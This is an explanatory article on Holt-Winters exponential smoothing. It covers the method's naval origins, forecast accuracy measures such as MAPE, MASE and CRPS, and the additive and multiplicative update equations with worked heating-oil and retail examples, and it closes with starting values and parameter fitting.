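# Holt-Winters exponential smoothing: how it forecasts, and its limits on economic and environmental time series

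## What Holt-Winters does and how forecasts are judged

Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, also called triple exponential smoothing, forecasts a time series (a run of measurements at regular intervals) using only the series' past values. It suits series with both a trend, which is a sustained rise or fall, and seasonality, which is a pattern that repeats over a fixed cycle. The method keeps running estimates of the level (the current value without its seasonal part), the trend (the change in the level per period) and a seasonal index for each season of the cycle. It updates these estimates with each new observation and combines them to make a forecast.

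Quarterly retail sales are a typical economic example. Suppose a retail chain sells goods worth 100, 110, 105 and 145 million dollars in the four quarters of one year and 106, 115, 112 and 155 million in the next. Sales jump every fourth quarter, when people shop for Christmas, and each quarter's sales are higher than a year earlier. The seasonal pattern repeats every four quarters, so the seasonal period, m, is 4. The monthly concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is an environmental example with m = 12. It rises from year to year as people burn fossil fuels and dips each northern summer, when plants take up carbon.

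The horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead being forecast. For a retailer with quarterly data ending in December, next year's fourth quarter is h = 4. For monthly carbon dioxide data, five years ahead is h = 60, so a small error in the estimated monthly trend is multiplied by 60.

Goodwin (2010), in *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing*, illustrates the method with a monthly sales forecast. In January the level is 500 units and the trend is 5 units a month. March has a seasonal index of 1.2, meaning that March sales normally run 20% above the level. The forecast for March is (500 + 2 × 5) × 1.2 = 612 units. This form of the method multiplies by the seasonal index, while the additive form adds a fixed number of units.

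### From submarines to saucepans

Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces smoothing with fading weights to Robert G. Brown, an operations research analyst whom the US Navy assigned to anti-submarine work in 1944. Brown's tracking model ran on a mechanical computing device and estimated a submarine's speed and the angle at which a destroyer should fire its depth charges. In the early 1950s he adapted the model to data that arrive period by period and used it to forecast demand for naval spare parts. It needed less stored data than a moving average, and the Navy adopted it in its inventory systems during that decade.

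Charles Holt worked independently of Brown, with support from the US Office of Naval Research. He developed a similar method for trends but an entirely different one for seasonal patterns, and described both in a 1957 memorandum. Forecasters cited the memorandum for decades, although the full version had never been published, according to the introductory note *Charles Holt's report on exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004). In a later memoir, Holt said he did the work because firms needed a feasible way to forecast sales product by product.

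Peter Winters tested the method in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* (1960) on seven years of monthly sales of a cooking utensil, five years of two-monthly sales of one colour of paint in one can size, and seven years of monthly counts of cellars dug for prefabricated houses. Winters used the early part of each series to set the starting values, then moved through the rest one period at a time, "pretending that the future was unknown", and compared each forecast with what happened next. The method was more accurate than both a naive forecast and a conventional forecasting model. It also needed less storage than the better of these two, but slightly more computing time. However, three series are weak evidence for any general claim. Winters also experimented with different smoothing parameters on the later data, whereas a stricter test would fix them before that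 period began.

### Simple exponential smoothing

The simplest member of the family estimates a level and nothing else. Its forecast for the next period is a weighted average of the newest observation and the forecast previously made for that observation:

next forecast = α × newest observation + (1 − α) × previous forecast

The smoothing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. Since the previous forecast was an average of the same kind, repeated substitution turns the formula into a weighted average of the whole history, in which the observation j periods before the newest has the weight α(1 − α)^j. With α = 0.3 the first weights are:

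| Observation | Newest | 1 period earlier | 2 earlier | 3 earlier | 4 earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.072 |

Each observation gets 70% of the weight of the next newer one, so the five newest carry 83% of the total. A computer can discard all the old observations because the previous forecast already summarizes them. This mattered a great deal in 1960 to a firm with tens of thousands of products.

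A large α lets the level follow real changes quickly but also lets more random noise into the forecast. At α = 1, the forecast repeats the last observation. In the textbook section *Simple exponential smoothing*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos fitted the method to annual oil production in Saudi Arabia and obtained α = 0.83. They forecast 542.68 million tonnes for each year from 2014 to 2016, because the method projects only a level, which is the same at every horizon. Applied to carbon dioxide data, it would lag behind the rise and miss the yearly swing.

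Adding seasonal indices without a trend does not solve the problem. Winters pointed out that on a steadily growing monthly series, the twelve indices, which should sum to 12, begin to sum to more because they absorb some of the growth. The full method therefore estimates the level, trend and seasonal index separately, using smoothing parameters α, β and γ respectively.

### Four procedures under one name

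Researchers who report results for "exponential smoothing" may have tested any of the following.

| Procedure | Trend in the forecast | Seasonal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters | Straight line | Revised with each new observation |
| Damped Holt-Winters | Increments shrink by a factor φ each period, so the line flattens | Revised with each new observation |
| Holt's method on seasonally adjusted data | Straight line | A separate procedure removes it first and restores it afterwards |
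| Automatic ETS | Whatever the software selects, possibly none | Whatever the software selects, possibly none |

The choice between a straight-line trend and a damped one matters more at longer horizons. In Goodwin's example, a straight-line trend raises the level by 10 units over two months and a damped trend with φ = 0.9 raises it by 8.55, a difference that hardly any test could detect. Over 24 months, the straight line adds 120 units and the damped trend about 41. Gardner concluded from the research up to 2005 that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. This finding shouldn't be credited to the original Holt-Winters method, which doesn't damp the trend and whose long forecasts can be quite different.

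When Holt's method is applied to seasonally adjusted data, its accuracy depends partly on the adjustment. If the analyst estimates the seasonal pattern once and then holds it fixed, the forecasts may be steadier than those of Holt-Winters on a short, noisy series but worse on one whose seasonal pattern is changing.

Automatic ETS fits many models from the exponential smoothing family to each series and keeps the one with the best information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. Its average error across a thousand series therefore combines results from many different models. Some of those results will come from Holt-Winters, but others may come from simple exponential smoothing, which has no trend or seasonal index and so can't show how well either works.

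### Testing on data held back from fitting

A method with enough parameters can fit any past data perfectly and still forecast badly. Forecasters therefore choose the parameters on the earlier part of a series (the training data) and measure errors on the later part (the test data). Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, say the test set is usually about 20% of the sample and advise making it at least as long as the longest forecast horizon of interest.

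Results from a single split depend a good deal on luck. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) note in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* that one series with one starting date yields only one forecast at each horizon, and that its error may reflect something peculiar to that period. For example, almost any trend method will look worse than it is if a retail forecast starts just before a recession, and better than it is if the forecast starts in a calm year.

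A rolling origin addresses this problem. With ten years of quarterly data, an analyst might fit the method to the first six years, forecast the next four quarters, then add one quarter to the training data and forecast again. By the end of the series, this gives thirteen forecasts at each of the four horizons instead of one. Winters's period-by-period test in 1960 worked similarly. If the data contain no sudden break, however, a rolling origin cannot show what one would do, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that it will then grossly understate future errors.

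The choice of test series and competing methods matters as much as the test procedure. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing methods in the situations where people will use them and against reasonable alternatives. By that standard, a method's success in forecasting monthly saucepan sales is weak evidence that it will forecast river flow well.

### Measures of accuracy

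The plainest summary of a set of errors is their average size, the mean absolute error. It is in the units of the data, so it cannot compare a method's performance on dollars with its performance on parts per million. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, removes the units by dividing each error by the actual value:

MAPE = average of 100 × |actual − forecast| / |actual|

Percentage errors can become very large when actual values are near zero, and they are undefined at zero. They also require a meaningful zero, so they don't work for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Errors of the same size can get different scores. A forecast of 150 against an actual value of 100 has an error of 50%, while a forecast of 100 against an actual value of 150 has an error of 33%. For carbon dioxide, percentage errors can make a large error look small. An error of 2 parts per million is only about 0.5%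 of a concentration above 420, but it is most of a year's rise.

sMAPE, the "symmetric" variant, divides by the average of the actual and forecast values:

sMAPE = average of 200 × |actual − forecast| / (|actual| + |forecast|)

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) remains unstable when actual values are near zero, because a good forecast will also be near zero, making the denominator small. Some versions omit the absolute value signs in the denominator and can therefore be negative.

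Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, as a replacement. It divides the mean absolute error on the test data by the mean absolute error of a simple benchmark forecast on the training data. For seasonal data the benchmark is usually the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value of the same season one cycle earlier. In the first two years of the retail example its errors are 6, 5, 7 and 10, an average of 7. Suppose that some method then forecasts the third year as follows:

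| Quarter | Actual | Forecast | Absolute error | Seasonal naive forecast | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 111 | 2 | 106 | 7 |
| 2 | 119 | 123 | 4 | 115 | 4 |
| 3 | 120 | 117 | 3 | 112 | 8 |
| 4 | 162 | 167 | 5 | 155 | 7 |
| Average | | | 3.5 | | 6.5 |

The method's MASE is 3.5 / 7 = 0.50, and the seasonal naive forecast's is 6.5 / 7 = 0.93 on the same test year. The method's MAPE and sMAPE are both 2.7%.

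A MASE below 1 means that the method's average error on the test data was smaller than the benchmark's average error *on the training data*. The method may still have done worse than the benchmark on the test data, so a reader needs the test scores of both. The reader also needs to check the denominator, because some researchers, including Hyndman and Koehler in their own application, scale by the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last observation whatever the season. In the retail example, that forecast misses by 21.3 on average over the training data, and scaling by it lowers the same method's MASE from 0.50 to 0.16 without any change in the method's forecasts. MASE values from two studies are comparable only if both used the same scaling and the same data.

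All these measures judge a single number per period. The continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, judges a whole forecast distribution. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the distribution and y is the actual value, then

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

For a forecast that consists of one number, the second term is zero and CRPS equals the absolute error. The score is in the units of the data, and lower is better. In the fourth quarter above, sales were 162, so the single forecast of 167 scores 5. A forecast that gives equal chances to 162 and 172 has the same centre but scores 2.5, because its spread is reasonable. Equal chances of 147 and 187 score 10, because the spread is too wide. The organisers of an ecological forecasting challenge adopted CRPS because it combines accuracy and precision, and they also compare every entry with a null model, as described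 in their scoring guide, *How did my forecast perform?*

### The rival methods

Any seasonal method should at least beat the seasonal naive forecast, which can itself be competitive. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* reports that, for quarterly Australian beer production from 2008 to 2010, the seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 0.94, against 4.01 for the plain naive forecast. Beating only the plain naive forecast on such a series is weak evidence that a method forecasts well.

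ARIMA models forecast a series from its past values and past errors, usually after differencing (replacing values with their changes). The Theta method, in its standard form, combines simple exponential smoothing with a drift equal to half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data, usually after seasonal adjustment.

Regression can use outside variables that are causes or indicators, such as prices, income or rainfall. Holt-Winters omits these by design. Winters accepted sales history as the only input because a behavioural model would have to be built anew for each application. Regression has less of an advantage when the outside variables must also be forecast.

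Machine learning methods, such as neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, estimate flexible relationships, often from many series at once. Hewamalage and colleagues consider these methods competitive when data are plentiful, but show that without suitable preparation the models do poorly once a rising series exceeds the range of its training data.

Forecasting foundation models are large neural networks trained on many series and then applied to new ones without further training, so an organisation does not have to build and maintain a model for each series. Testing them on old data is difficult because their training data may already include the values they are asked to forecast. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, cites a count of 401 datasets used across 22 published models, of which only 6% had never appeared in any of the models' training data.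 Even a series that is missing from the training data may have moved with others that are in it, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hyndman also cites a 2024 critique by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that papers routinely compared these networks with poorly tuned statistical methods. Hyndman advises organisations to run rolling-origin tests on their own data and compare the networks with well-implemented ETS, ARIMA and Theta forecasts.

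## How the level, trend and seasonal pattern are updated

Holt-Winters stores a level, a trend and one index for each season, so a quarterly series needs six numbers and a monthly series needs fourteen. When a new observation arrives, the method revises the level, the trend and the index for the current season. Each of the other indices stays the same until its season returns.

### The additive equations

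In the additive form, a seasonal index is an amount in the units of the data. If a heating oil dealer records sales in thousands of litres, and first-quarter sales are normally 10,000 litres above the level, the first-quarter index is +10.

Write yₜ for the observation in period t, ℓₜ for the level, bₜ for the trend and sₜ for the seasonal index. The subscript t−1 refers to the previous period, and t−m to the same season one cycle earlier. The equations are:

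Level: ℓₜ = α(yₜ − sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

Trend: bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

Seasonal index: sₜ = γ(yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ − bₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)sₜ₋ₘ

Each equation is a weighted average of new evidence and an old estimate, as in simple exponential smoothing. For the level, the new evidence is yₜ − sₜ₋ₘ, the observation minus its usual seasonal amount. The old estimate is the previous level plus one period of trend.

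The method updates the trend using the latest change in the level. It doesn't use the change in the raw observations because that includes the seasonal swing. For example, a dealer with a seasonal index of −15 in the third quarter and +10 in the fourth sells about 25 more units in the fourth quarter even if the business isn't growing.

For the seasonal index, the new evidence is the observation minus the sum of the previous level and trend. The old estimate is the index for the same season a year earlier.

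The forecast made at the end of period t for h periods ahead is:

forecast = ℓₜ + h·bₜ + sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ

The last term is the latest index for the target season. The formula holds for horizons up to one full cycle, and longer forecasts reuse the same indices. A forecast for the first quarter five years from now therefore uses the same seasonal index as one for the next first quarter.

### One quarter of heating oil sales

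At the end of a year, the dealer's level is 100 and the trend is 2 per quarter. The indices for the four quarters are +10, −5, −15 and +10, which sum to zero. The smoothing parameters, which analysts usually estimate from past data, are α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2.

The forecast for the first quarter is 100 + 2 + 10 = 112. The dealer actually sells 118, so the estimates become:

New level = 0.3 × (118 − 10) + 0.7 × (100 + 2) = 103.8

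New trend = 0.1 × (103.8 − 100) + 0.9 × 2 = 2.18

New first-quarter index = 0.2 × (118 − 100 − 2) + 0.8 × 10 = 11.2

The next four forecasts follow from these numbers and the three unchanged indices:

| Quarter | Calculation | New forecast | Forecast before the 118 arrived | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 103.8 + 2.18 − 5 | 100.98 | 99 | +1.98 |
| Third | 103.8 + 2 × 2.18 − 15 | 93.16 | 91 | +2.16 |
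| Fourth | 103.8 + 3 × 2.18 + 10 | 120.34 | 118 | +2.34 |
| First of next year | 103.8 + 4 × 2.18 + 11.2 | 123.72 | 120 | +3.72 |

A first quarter that is higher than forecast raises every later forecast. The increases grow with the horizon because the trend is now steeper. The increase is by far the largest for the next first quarter, because that forecast also uses the higher first-quarter index.

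### The error form

The same update is shorter in terms of the forecast error e, which is the observation minus the forecast, here 118 − 112 = 6. By definition, yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋ₘ + e. The seasonally adjusted observation yₜ − sₜ₋ₘ is therefore ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + e, and averaging it with ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ leaves only a fraction α of the error in the new level. The level has then changed by bₜ₋₁ + αe. Averaging that change with the old trend leaves a fraction β of αe in the new trend. The same substitution in the seasonal equation leaves γe in the index:

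ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αe

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβe

sₜ = sₜ₋ₘ + γe

In the example, the error of 6 adds 1.8 to the level, on top of the 2 units of trend. The error also adds 0.18 to the trend and 1.2 to the first-quarter index. Gardner notes that the weighted-average equations are still widely used, although the error form is simpler and gives equivalent forecasts.

When the error e is zero, the level moves forward by the trend and nothing else changes. According to *Equations for the Smoothing Models*, the statistics package SAS sets e to zero when an observation is missing.

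Holt-Winters divides the error in the same proportions whatever the cause, because its equations contain no information about why the dealer sold 6 more than forecast. New customers may have arrived for good, in which case the level should rise. Households may now heat their homes more in winter, in which case the first-quarter index should rise. Or January may have been unusually cold, in which case no estimate should change. After the update, the level and the first-quarter index add up to 103.8 + 11.2 = 115, halfway between the forecast and actual sales, because α + γ = 0.5. The method in effect treats the other half of the error as noise.

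If the cause was a cold January, all three revisions were mistakes. Goodwin warns that an unusual value is likely to distort the estimates this way. Suppose second-quarter sales are 99, as forecast before the cold quarter. The current forecast is 100.98, so the error is −1.98. The level becomes 105.39 and the trend 2.12, whereas without the cold quarter they would have been 104 and 2. If sales stay on their original path, the excess in the level falls from 1.8 after the first quarter to 0.8 by the end of the year. The first-quarter index stays at 11.2 throughout, because only first-quarter sales can revise it.

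In the error form, an error e changes the forecast h periods ahead by α(1 + hβ)e, plus γe if that period falls in the same season. A single cold first quarter raises the forecast for the first quarter five years later (h = 20) by 0.3 × 3 × 6 + 1.2 = 6.6, which is more than the extra oil the cold caused the dealer to sell.

### Why the indices stop summing to zero

The dealer's four indices summed to zero before the update and sum to 1.2 after it, because only one of them changed. Their average of 0.3 belongs in the level, so an analyst can subtract 0.3 from each index and add 0.3 to the level, which becomes 104.1. This doesn't change any forecast. The second-quarter forecast, for example, is still 104.1 + 2.18 − 5.3 = 100.98.

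Gardner concludes that the additive method does not need this correction if only forecast accuracy matters. The correction does matter when the level or seasonal pattern is used as an estimate in its own right. In a test by Archibald and Koehler that Gardner cites, the uncorrected method's estimates were off by more than 5% in 12 of 401 monthly series. Correcting the indices but not the level is worse than correcting neither, since in the example it would lower every forecast by 0.3.

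### Smoothing parameters near 0 and near 1

The table below shows the effect of setting one parameter to 0 or 1 in the heating oil example while the other two keep their values.

| Parameter | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|
| α | The level moves forward by the trend, whatever the observation: 102 | The level equals the observation minus its old index: 108 |
| β | The trend keeps its old value: 2 | The trend equals the latest change in the level: 3.8 |
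| γ | The index keeps its old value: 10 | The index equals the observation minus the old level plus trend: 16 |

As in simple exponential smoothing, a larger smoothing parameter makes the method respond faster to real changes but also to noise. The same value makes a seasonal index adapt more slowly than the level, because the method updates the level every period but each index only once per cycle. With α = 0.3, the weight on an old level halves in about two quarters, while with γ = 0.2, the weight on an old index takes about three years to halve.

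Data on international tourism in Australia show how a forecast error changes the level, trend and seasonal pattern. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook section *Holt-Winters’ seasonal method* lists estimates of all three for the number of nights tourists spent there in each quarter from 2005 to 2015. The additive version forecast 43.51 million nights for the fourth quarter of 2007, but the actual figure was 38.84 million, an error of −4.67 million. The level ended up 1.43 million below the previous level plus trend, which implies an α of about 0.31. The fourth-quarter index fell from 2.30 to 0.31 million, which implies a γ of about 0.43. The trend stayed at 0.70 million in every quarter, so β must have been very close to 0. A nearly fixed trend did little harm here, since the level rose by an average of 0.70 million per quarter over the eleven years.

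Large parameters can make forecasts much less accurate. Winters applied the multiplicative form of the method to the cooking utensil series, trying every combination of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the three parameters. The best combination was 0.2 for the level, 0.2 for the trend and 0.6 for the seasonal index, which gave one-month-ahead errors with a standard deviation of 487 units. With 0.2 for the level but 1 for the trend and 0.8 for the seasonal index, the standard deviation was 20,850 units, more than ten times the product's average monthly sales. When the trend parameter is 1, the next forecast includes the entire latest change in the level, even if much of that change was noise.

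The grid also illustrates the product αβ in the error form. When α was 0, changing the trend parameter made no difference to Winters's results, because the error had no effect on the trend.

A parameter of 0 can reflect a stable pattern as well as noisy data. For the series on cellars dug for prefabricated houses, Winters got the best results with 0.4 for the level and 0 for both the trend and the seasonal index. This series also had the smallest errors relative to its average. Winters reasoned that the trend and seasonal pattern hardly changed, so there was little to gain from revising starting estimates that were still accurate.

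### The multiplicative equations

In the multiplicative form, where a seasonal index is a ratio to the level, the method divides by the index where the additive form subtracts it:

Level: ℓₜ = α(yₜ / sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

Trend: bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

Seasonal index: sₜ = γ yₜ / (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)sₜ₋ₘ

Forecast = (ℓₜ + h·bₜ) × sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ

The trend equation is the same as before, so the level still grows by an amount per period rather than a percentage. The seasonal indices now sum to about m, instead of zero, over a full cycle. According to SAS, the data and all predictions must be strictly positive, which rules out this form for series such as winter temperatures in Celsius.

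Suppose the heating oil dealer uses indices of 1.10, 0.95, 0.85 and 1.10, which match the additive ones when the level is 100. The first-quarter forecast is (100 + 2) × 1.10 = 112.2. Sales are again 118, so the error is 5.8 and the estimates become:

New level = 0.3 × 118 / 1.10 + 0.7 × 102 = 103.58

New trend = 0.1 × 3.58 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.16

New first-quarter index = 0.2 × 118 / 102 + 0.8 × 1.10 = 1.111

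The next four forecasts differ from the additive ones mainly in the size of the seasonal swing:

| Quarter | Multiplicative forecast | Additive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 100.45 | 100.98 |
| Third | 91.71 | 93.16 |
| Fourth | 121.06 | 120.34 |
| First of next year | 124.71 | 123.72 |

In the multiplicative form, peaks rise further above the level and troughs fall further below it as the level increases. The better form for a series depends mostly on whether its seasonal swings grow with its level.

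In error form, a forecast error e changes the level by αe / sₜ₋ₘ beyond the usual trend, the trend by αβe / sₜ₋ₘ and the seasonal index by γe / (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁). An error of 5.8 therefore adds 1.58 to the level in the first quarter, when the index is 1.10, but would add 2.05 in the third quarter, when the index is 0.85, because 5.8 units are a larger share of sales when sales are normally low.

The multiplicative version fitted to the Australian tourism data had a γ close to 0, and its four seasonal indices stayed at 1.24, 0.77, 0.96 and 1.02 (to two decimals) for eleven years. The poor fourth quarter of 2007 therefore lowered the level and reduced the trend from 0.70 to 0.66, but left the fourth-quarter index at 1.02. In the additive version, over 40% of the error had gone into that index. For the fourth quarter of 2008, the additive version forecast 43.48 million nights and the multiplicative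 version 44.16 million. The actual figure was 42.80 million, so lowering the index had helped that time, but the multiplicative version fitted the data better over the whole period.

### Two versions of the seasonal equation

Many books and programs use a different seasonal equation, which compares the observation with the *new* level. With δ as its smoothing parameter, the additive version is:

sₜ = δ(yₜ − ℓₜ) + (1 − δ)sₜ₋ₘ

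Winters published the new-level version in 1960, and it is usually the older of the two in print. Gardner points out that Holt's 1957 memorandum had used the old level plus trend, but Holt and Winters both dropped that version in 1960. The earlier version later came back into use with the statistical models behind exponential smoothing. One argument for it is that each estimate can be updated without first calculating the new level.

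For the additive method, the choice makes no difference to the forecasts if the analyst converts the parameter. The new level has already absorbed αe, so the gap yₜ − ℓₜ equals sₜ₋ₘ + (1 − α)e. The index therefore changes by δ(1 − α)e, and the two versions agree when:

γ = δ(1 − α)

In the heating oil example, γ = 0.2 and α = 0.3, so δ is 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286. The new-level equation then gives 0.286 × (118 − 103.8) + 0.714 × 10 = 11.2, as before. An analyst who copied 0.2 into a program that takes δ would get 10.84.

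The conversion explains why the usual upper limit on γ is 1 − α, which corresponds to δ = 1. At that limit, the new level and the new index add up exactly to the latest observation, and a larger γ would push their sum past it. The conversion also explains why the seasonal parameter made no difference in Winters's grid when the level parameter was 1. In that case the change in level accounts for the entire error, so the index does not change.

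Published seasonal parameters can look extreme for the same reason. In *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure*, Chatfield (1978) fitted the multiplicative method to six seasonal economic series and estimated a seasonal parameter of 1.0 for four of them. One of the four was manufacturing employment in Canada, which had a level parameter of 0.6. Chatfield used the new-level equation, so the equivalent γ for that series is only about 0.4. The seasonal pattern still changes fast, but the index doesn't absorb all of each error.

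For the multiplicative method the conversion is only approximate. The new-level version is:

sₜ = δ yₜ / ℓₜ + (1 − δ)sₜ₋ₘ

With γ = δ(1 − α), this version changes the index by γe / ℓₜ, while the version given earlier changes it by γe / (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁). The two changes are nearly equal when the new level is close to the old level plus trend. In the heating oil example, the new-level version gives an index of 1.1112 and the other gives 1.1114. But if a supply failure had cut sales to 30, the indices would have been 0.893 and 0.939, and that difference alone would make next year's first-quarter forecasts differ by about 5%.

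Koehler, Snyder and Ord found, according to Gardner, that the two versions differ little as long as all three smoothing parameters are below about 0.3. They also warned that the version with the old level plus trend can produce negative indices unless the forecast errors are much less variable than the data. If the data are positive and γ is between 0 and 1, this can happen only when a falling trend takes the old level plus trend below zero. In 2006, Gardner could cite no evidence on which version forecasts real series better.

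Both versions are in common use. *Holt-Winters’ seasonal method* uses the old level plus trend, while SAS uses the new level, as does the multiplicative method in Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Winters' Method*. The symbols vary as well:

| Source | Level parameter | Trend parameter | Seasonal parameter | Seasonal equation uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations at the start of this section | α | β | γ | Old level plus trend |
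| Winters | A | C | B | New level |
| Chatfield | α | γ | β | New level |
| SAS and Minitab | α | γ | δ | New level |

A reported γ of 0.2 may therefore be the smoothing parameter for either the trend or the seasonal index. The direction of the scale can also vary. Chatfield mentions a 1975 study by D. J. Reid in which each parameter was one minus Chatfield's own, so a small value meant a *fast* response.

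## Starting values, smoothing parameters and the history required

Each Holt-Winters update revises an earlier estimate, so the method needs a starting level, a starting trend and a starting index for every season. It also needs values for the smoothing parameters α, β and γ. An analyst has to get all of these from the same history, and the shorter that history is, the more the forecasts depend on how the analyst chooses them.

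### A start from eight quarters

The simplest procedure uses averages. Hyndman (2010), in *Initializing the Holt-Winters method*, gives these formulas for the additive form:

First level = average of the first cycle

First trend = (sum of the second cycle − sum of the first cycle) / m²

First seasonal indices = observations in the first cycle − first level

The retail chain described earlier had sales of 100, 110, 105 and 145 in its first year and 106, 115, 112 and 155 in its second. The two years sum to 460 and 488, so:

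First level = 460 / 4 = 115

First trend = (488 − 460) / 16 = 1.75

First seasonal indices = −15, −5, −10 and +30

Dividing the difference of 28 by 4 gives a growth of 7 in average quarterly sales over a year, and dividing by 4 again gives a growth of 1.75 per quarter. For the multiplicative form, the analyst divides each quarter's sales by the level instead of subtracting it, which gives seasonal indices of 0.87, 0.96, 0.91 and 1.26.

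The first year's average, 115, is used as the level at the end of that year, although it describes the middle. With a trend of 1.75 per quarter, the level a quarter and a half later should be about 2.6 higher. The seasonal indices are also slightly wrong, because growth during the year makes the first quarter look weaker and the fourth stronger than they are. The forecast for the first quarter of the second year is 115 + 1.75 − 15 = 101.75, and actual sales were 106. Hyndman says this start works "pretty well" but occasionally gives poor results on short, noisy series.

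Regression can avoid the timing problem, but only if it allows for the seasons. A straight line fitted to all eight sales figures rises by 4.6 per quarter, more than twice the actual growth, because each year ends with its highest quarter. Hyndman warns against this procedure, which some textbooks recommend. OriginLab's *Algorithm for Winter's Method* describes a better regression, which gives each season its own intercept and all seasons the same slope. On the retail data, that slope is 1.75.

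Hyndman prefers a decomposition. The analyst smooths the first two or three years with a moving average, subtracts the result from the data, and averages what remains for each season to get the indices. The analyst then removes the indices from the data and fits a straight line to get the level and trend. The three procedures give these starting values for the retail chain:

| | Averages | Regression with seasonal intercepts | Decomposition |
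|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the end of year 1 | 115.0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |
| Trend | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.82 |
| First-quarter index | −15.0 | −12.9 | −12.3 |
| Second-quarter index | −5.0 | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Third-quarter index | −10.0 | −10.9 | −10.4 |
| Fourth-quarter index | +30.0 | +28.9 | +28.2 |
| Forecast for the next quarter (actual: 106) | 101.8 | 106.5 | 107.1 |

The second and third forecasts are close partly because both procedures had already used the value 106. The decomposition's centred moving average needs half a year of data on either side, so eight quarters give only four smoothed values, and each seasonal index comes from a single observation.

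Some programs refine the starting values by backcasting. According to SAS's *Smoothing Model Calculations*, the program estimates a trend and seasonal indices by a regression with seasonal terms, smooths backwards from the newest observation to the oldest, and then starts the forward run from the resulting values.

### Fitting the parameters

A program can choose α, β and γ by trying different values, forecasting each period in the history from the ones before it, and finding the values that give the smallest sum of squared errors. With starting values based on averages and α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the retail chain's errors in the second year are 4.25, 0.10, 0.19 and 1.25, and their squares sum to 19.7. Raising α to 0.9 increases the sum to 26.6, so 0.3 fits better.

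However, the first error contributes 18.1 to each sum, and the smoothing parameters cannot reduce it because it depends only on the starting values. With the regression start and the original parameters, the sum falls to 4.6. In a series this short, the starting values matter more than a large change in α. One remedy is to leave the first years out of the sum as a run-in period, as Chatfield did, but this requires a long series.

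The other common criterion is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed data most probable under a statistical model. If the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, the logarithm of the likelihood for n observations is at best

log L = constant − (n / 2) × log(sum of squared errors / n)

The likelihood is largest when the sum of squared errors is smallest, so maximizing the likelihood gives the same parameters as minimizing the sum. The parameters can differ in a model where errors grow with the forecast, since a miss of 5 is then less probable on a forecast of 50 than on one of 500.

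In the statistical language R, the functions HoltWinters and ets estimate starting values and smoothing parameters differently. HoltWinters calculates the starting values by decomposition and then minimises squared one-step errors, according to R Documentation's *HoltWinters {stats}*. Hyndman explains that ets starts with rough estimates of the level, trend and seasonal indices and refines them together with the smoothing parameters. It uses likelihood by default, and R Documentation's *ets {forecast}* lists alternatives that include the average squared error over several horizons. That option may suit a retailer who orders stock a year ahead, because the best parameters for forecasting next month may not be the best for next December.

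Estimating the starting values together with the smoothing parameters avoids choosing them arbitrarily but adds many unknowns. Monthly data need 14 starting values: the level, the trend and 12 seasonal indices. Only 13 are free, because the seasonal indices must sum to zero. The three smoothing parameters bring the total to 16 unknowns. Gardner counts 17 for the damped version, which has one more parameter. Weekly data with a 52-week yearly cycle would have 56 without damping.

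Most search routines take small steps that reduce the error and stop when no small step helps, so they can stop at a local minimum, where the fit is better than at nearby values but worse than somewhere else. For example, a fast-moving level with nearly fixed seasonal indices and a steady level with fast-moving indices might both fit a run of high Decembers better than anything in between. Gardner therefore advises starting the search from several points. By default, HoltWinters starts from one, with α = 0.3 and the other two parameters at 0.1, according to R Documentation. An analyst can rerun it from low and high values of each parameter and keep the result with the smallest sum of squared errors. If two very different sets of parameters fit almost equally well, comparing their forecasts shows how much the choice matters.

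### How much the choices matter on average

In *The effect of initial values and loss functions on post-sample forecasting accuracy*, Makridakis and Hibon (1991) tested these choices on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition held in the early 1980s, using simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method and Holt's method with a damped trend. They tried up to seven kinds of starting values with five loss functions, which are formulas that combine the errors into a single number for a search to minimise. They then forecast up to 6 periods ahead for yearly data, 8 for quarterly and 18 for monthly.

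When they fitted the methods by minimising squared errors, the average MAPE over all series and horizons was:

| Method | Best start | Least-squares start | Worst start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing | 16.9% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Holt's method | 18.7% | 19.8% | 22.8% |
| Damped trend | 17.0% | 17.0% | 17.3% |

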